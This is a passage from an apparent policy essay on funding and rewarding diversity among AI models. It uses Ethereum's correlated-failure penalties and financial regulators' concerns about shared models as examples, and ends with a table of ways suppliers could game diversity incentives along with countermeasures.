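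**Governments** can subsidise several designs at once. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States backed two vaccine candidates for each of three technologies. The sovereign AI programmes described earlier also spend public money on separate models, but mostly without checking whether the models fail differently.

**Foundations** can't match the training budgets of the largest companies, but they could maintain test sets, keep old open-weight models running and pay for smaller models trained on unusual text. Governments and foundations already fund diversity in farming through the Crop Trust, which supports collections of crop seeds, including the vault at Svalbard in Norway. In 2015 researchers withdrew seeds from that vault to replace a collection in Aleppo that they could no longer reach. But a collection can be less varied than its size suggests. In 2010 the UN's Food and Agriculture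 Organization estimated that fewer than a third of the 7.4 million samples in the world's seed banks were distinct.

### Ethereum's penalties for failing together

Ethereum, a public blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in agreement), penalizes its participants more heavily when they fail together. These participants, called validators, each lock up a deposit in the network's currency, ether, and vote on new entries. An entry becomes final when validators with two thirds of all deposits agree. Each validator runs two programs, an execution client that processes transactions and a consensus client that handles the voting. Separate teams have written several versions of both from common specifications, much as in N-version programming.

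If a client with more than a third of the deposits fails, the others can't reach the two thirds needed to make new entries final. *The State of Ethereum in 2026*, by stake.fish, puts the most dangerous level at 66%, where a bug in one client could split the chain. *Client diversity*, a page on the Ethereum project's website, gives the ideal share for any consensus client as below 33%.

While no entries become final, validators that aren't voting lose more of their deposits in each successive epoch, a period of 6.4 minutes. After n epochs, about e^(−n²/2²⁵) of the deposit is left. The losses continue until the voting validators hold two thirds of the remaining deposits. The calculation below assumes that nobody repairs or replaces the failed client in the meantime.

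| Share of deposits on the failed client | What each of its users loses | When entries become final again |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a third | 0.4% in 40 days | They never stop |
| 41% | 28% | After 15 days |
| 50% | 50% | After 21 days |
| 84% | 90% | After 40 days |

The first and last rows match estimates that FXStreet (2024) reported. Under another rule, validators that sign contradictory votes lose a share of their deposit equal to three times the share of all deposits held by offenders in the same period of about 36 days. Each offender loses about 3% of its deposit if offenders hold 1% of all deposits, and all of it if they hold a third.

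The first of these penalties already applied in January 2024, when 84% of validators still ran the execution client Geth. That month, a bug in another client, Nethermind, took 8% of validators offline. Nethermind's developers fixed it within four hours, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*, but the incident made people ask what would happen if Geth failed. Coinbase, one of the largest operators, announced that it would move to several clients. Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug* reports that 6% of operators had switched within a week.

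| Execution client | January 2024 | October 2025, *Client diversity* | 2026, stake.fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geth | 84% | 41% | 50% |
| Nethermind | 8% | 38% | 25% |
| Besu | | 16% | 10% |

The two recent counts disagree because nobody can see directly which client every validator uses. Geth's share is above a third in both, so a serious bug in Geth could still stop entries from becoming final. Among consensus clients, stake.fish puts Lighthouse at 43%, Prysm at 31% and Teku at 14%. Prysm failed in December 2025 after the Fusaka upgrade, and *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* found that validators hardly switched afterwards. Some large operators have diversified much more. LambdaClass' *Six months of ethrex in production* quotes one that runs five execution clients and six consensus clients.

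Even clients with separate code can fail together. In May 2023, Ethereum twice stopped finalizing blocks for a time after the same kind of outdated votes overloaded two of its clients, Prysm and Teku.

Ethereum's experience suggests that a severe penalty isn't enough to make people diversify if they consider the failure unlikely. Most of the change came after an incident that made the risk visible and put pressure on large operators. The penalty's great advantage is that it depends on whether validators actually fail together, whatever their clients are called. The client Erigon, for instance, began as a modified version of Geth. A validator that moves from Geth to Erigon appears to add diversity, but if both clients contain the same bug, it loses money along with Geth's users.

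An energy regulator could multiply the fine for a dangerous plan according to how many operators approved similar plans because of the same fault. The multiplier would need a limit, because if the common model is wrong on 4% of plans and an unusual one on 10%, a multiplier above 2.5 would make the worse model cheaper to use. Ethereum collects deposits in advance, whereas a utility might go bankrupt before it pays the fine.

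### What financial regulators ask

Financial regulators have studied reliance on the same AI models more closely than most other regulators have. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, wrote in *Financial Stability in Focus* that its main worry was that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. The *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* reports that the committee had seen no sign that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly.

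Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank has since begun simulating herding, in which many AI agents make the same trades. Herding can cause a crash even if no agent makes a mistake, because a sale that is sensible for one fund can do damage if every fund makes it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, adds that AI is deepening the links between firms through shared technologies and providers.

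The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, focuses on suppliers. In October 2025 it advised authorities to examine how critical and concentrated firms' AI suppliers are, and how easily they can be replaced (FSB, 2025). A-Team Insight reports that the board also wants supervisors to look for reliance on common data or pre-trained models. The board admits that market correlations are hard to monitor because data are scarce. In June 2026 it proposed twelve "sound practices" for firms, including managing supply chain concentration, according to Orrick (2026). GFMA (2026), an industry body, replied that regulators should not turn these practices into prescriptive rules.

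So both institutions now ask whether firms depend on the same models, but neither appears to charge them for it. The world's most important banks already have to hold extra capital, starting at 1% of their risk-weighted assets, and one of the criteria is how hard a bank would be to replace. Regulators could add a similar charge for decisions that rest on a widely shared model. Counting suppliers wouldn't be enough to set that charge, though. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an industry group that advises the Bank noted that failures can coincide even where the underlying models differ.

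### Collecting the money without being different

Any payment for diversity gives suppliers and buyers a reason to look more diverse than they are.

| Scheme | How to cheat | What the payer should require |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement rule for two suppliers | Offer two brands built on one base model | A joint test on cases neither supplier has seen |
| Lower insurance premium | Install a second model and ignore its objections | Logs that show which objections stopped a plan |
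| Capital charge on common models | Fine-tune the common model and register it under a new name | Records of each model's ancestry, and a joint test |
| Subsidy for a separate model | Train from random weights on text the leading model wrote | The source of the training text, and a joint test |
| Grant for a varied research team | Prompt one model to play several critics | Proof that the members have different base models |
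| Penalty for joint failure | Conceal mistakes | Independent incident reports and a deposit |

Singer and Garzino Demo explain why some systems that sound varied don't count as diverse. Many large models use a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. These parts are trained together towards a single objective and share blind spots. Similarly, a model that criticises its own answer generally still lacks any knowledge it was missing when it wrote the answer.

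A joint test can also fail if the payer rewards disagreement. Suppose a supplier copies the leading checker, which is wrong on 4% of plans, and reverses the copy's verdict on a random tenth of plans. The correlation between their errors drops from 1 to 0.46, but both are still wrong on 3.6% of plans, and the copy's error rate rises to 13.2%. The payer should instead pay for each planted fault that the leading checker misses and the new one catches, and deduct something for each false alarm. Random reversals would then earn the supplier very little, because each fault they caught would come with more than twenty false alarms or missed faults.
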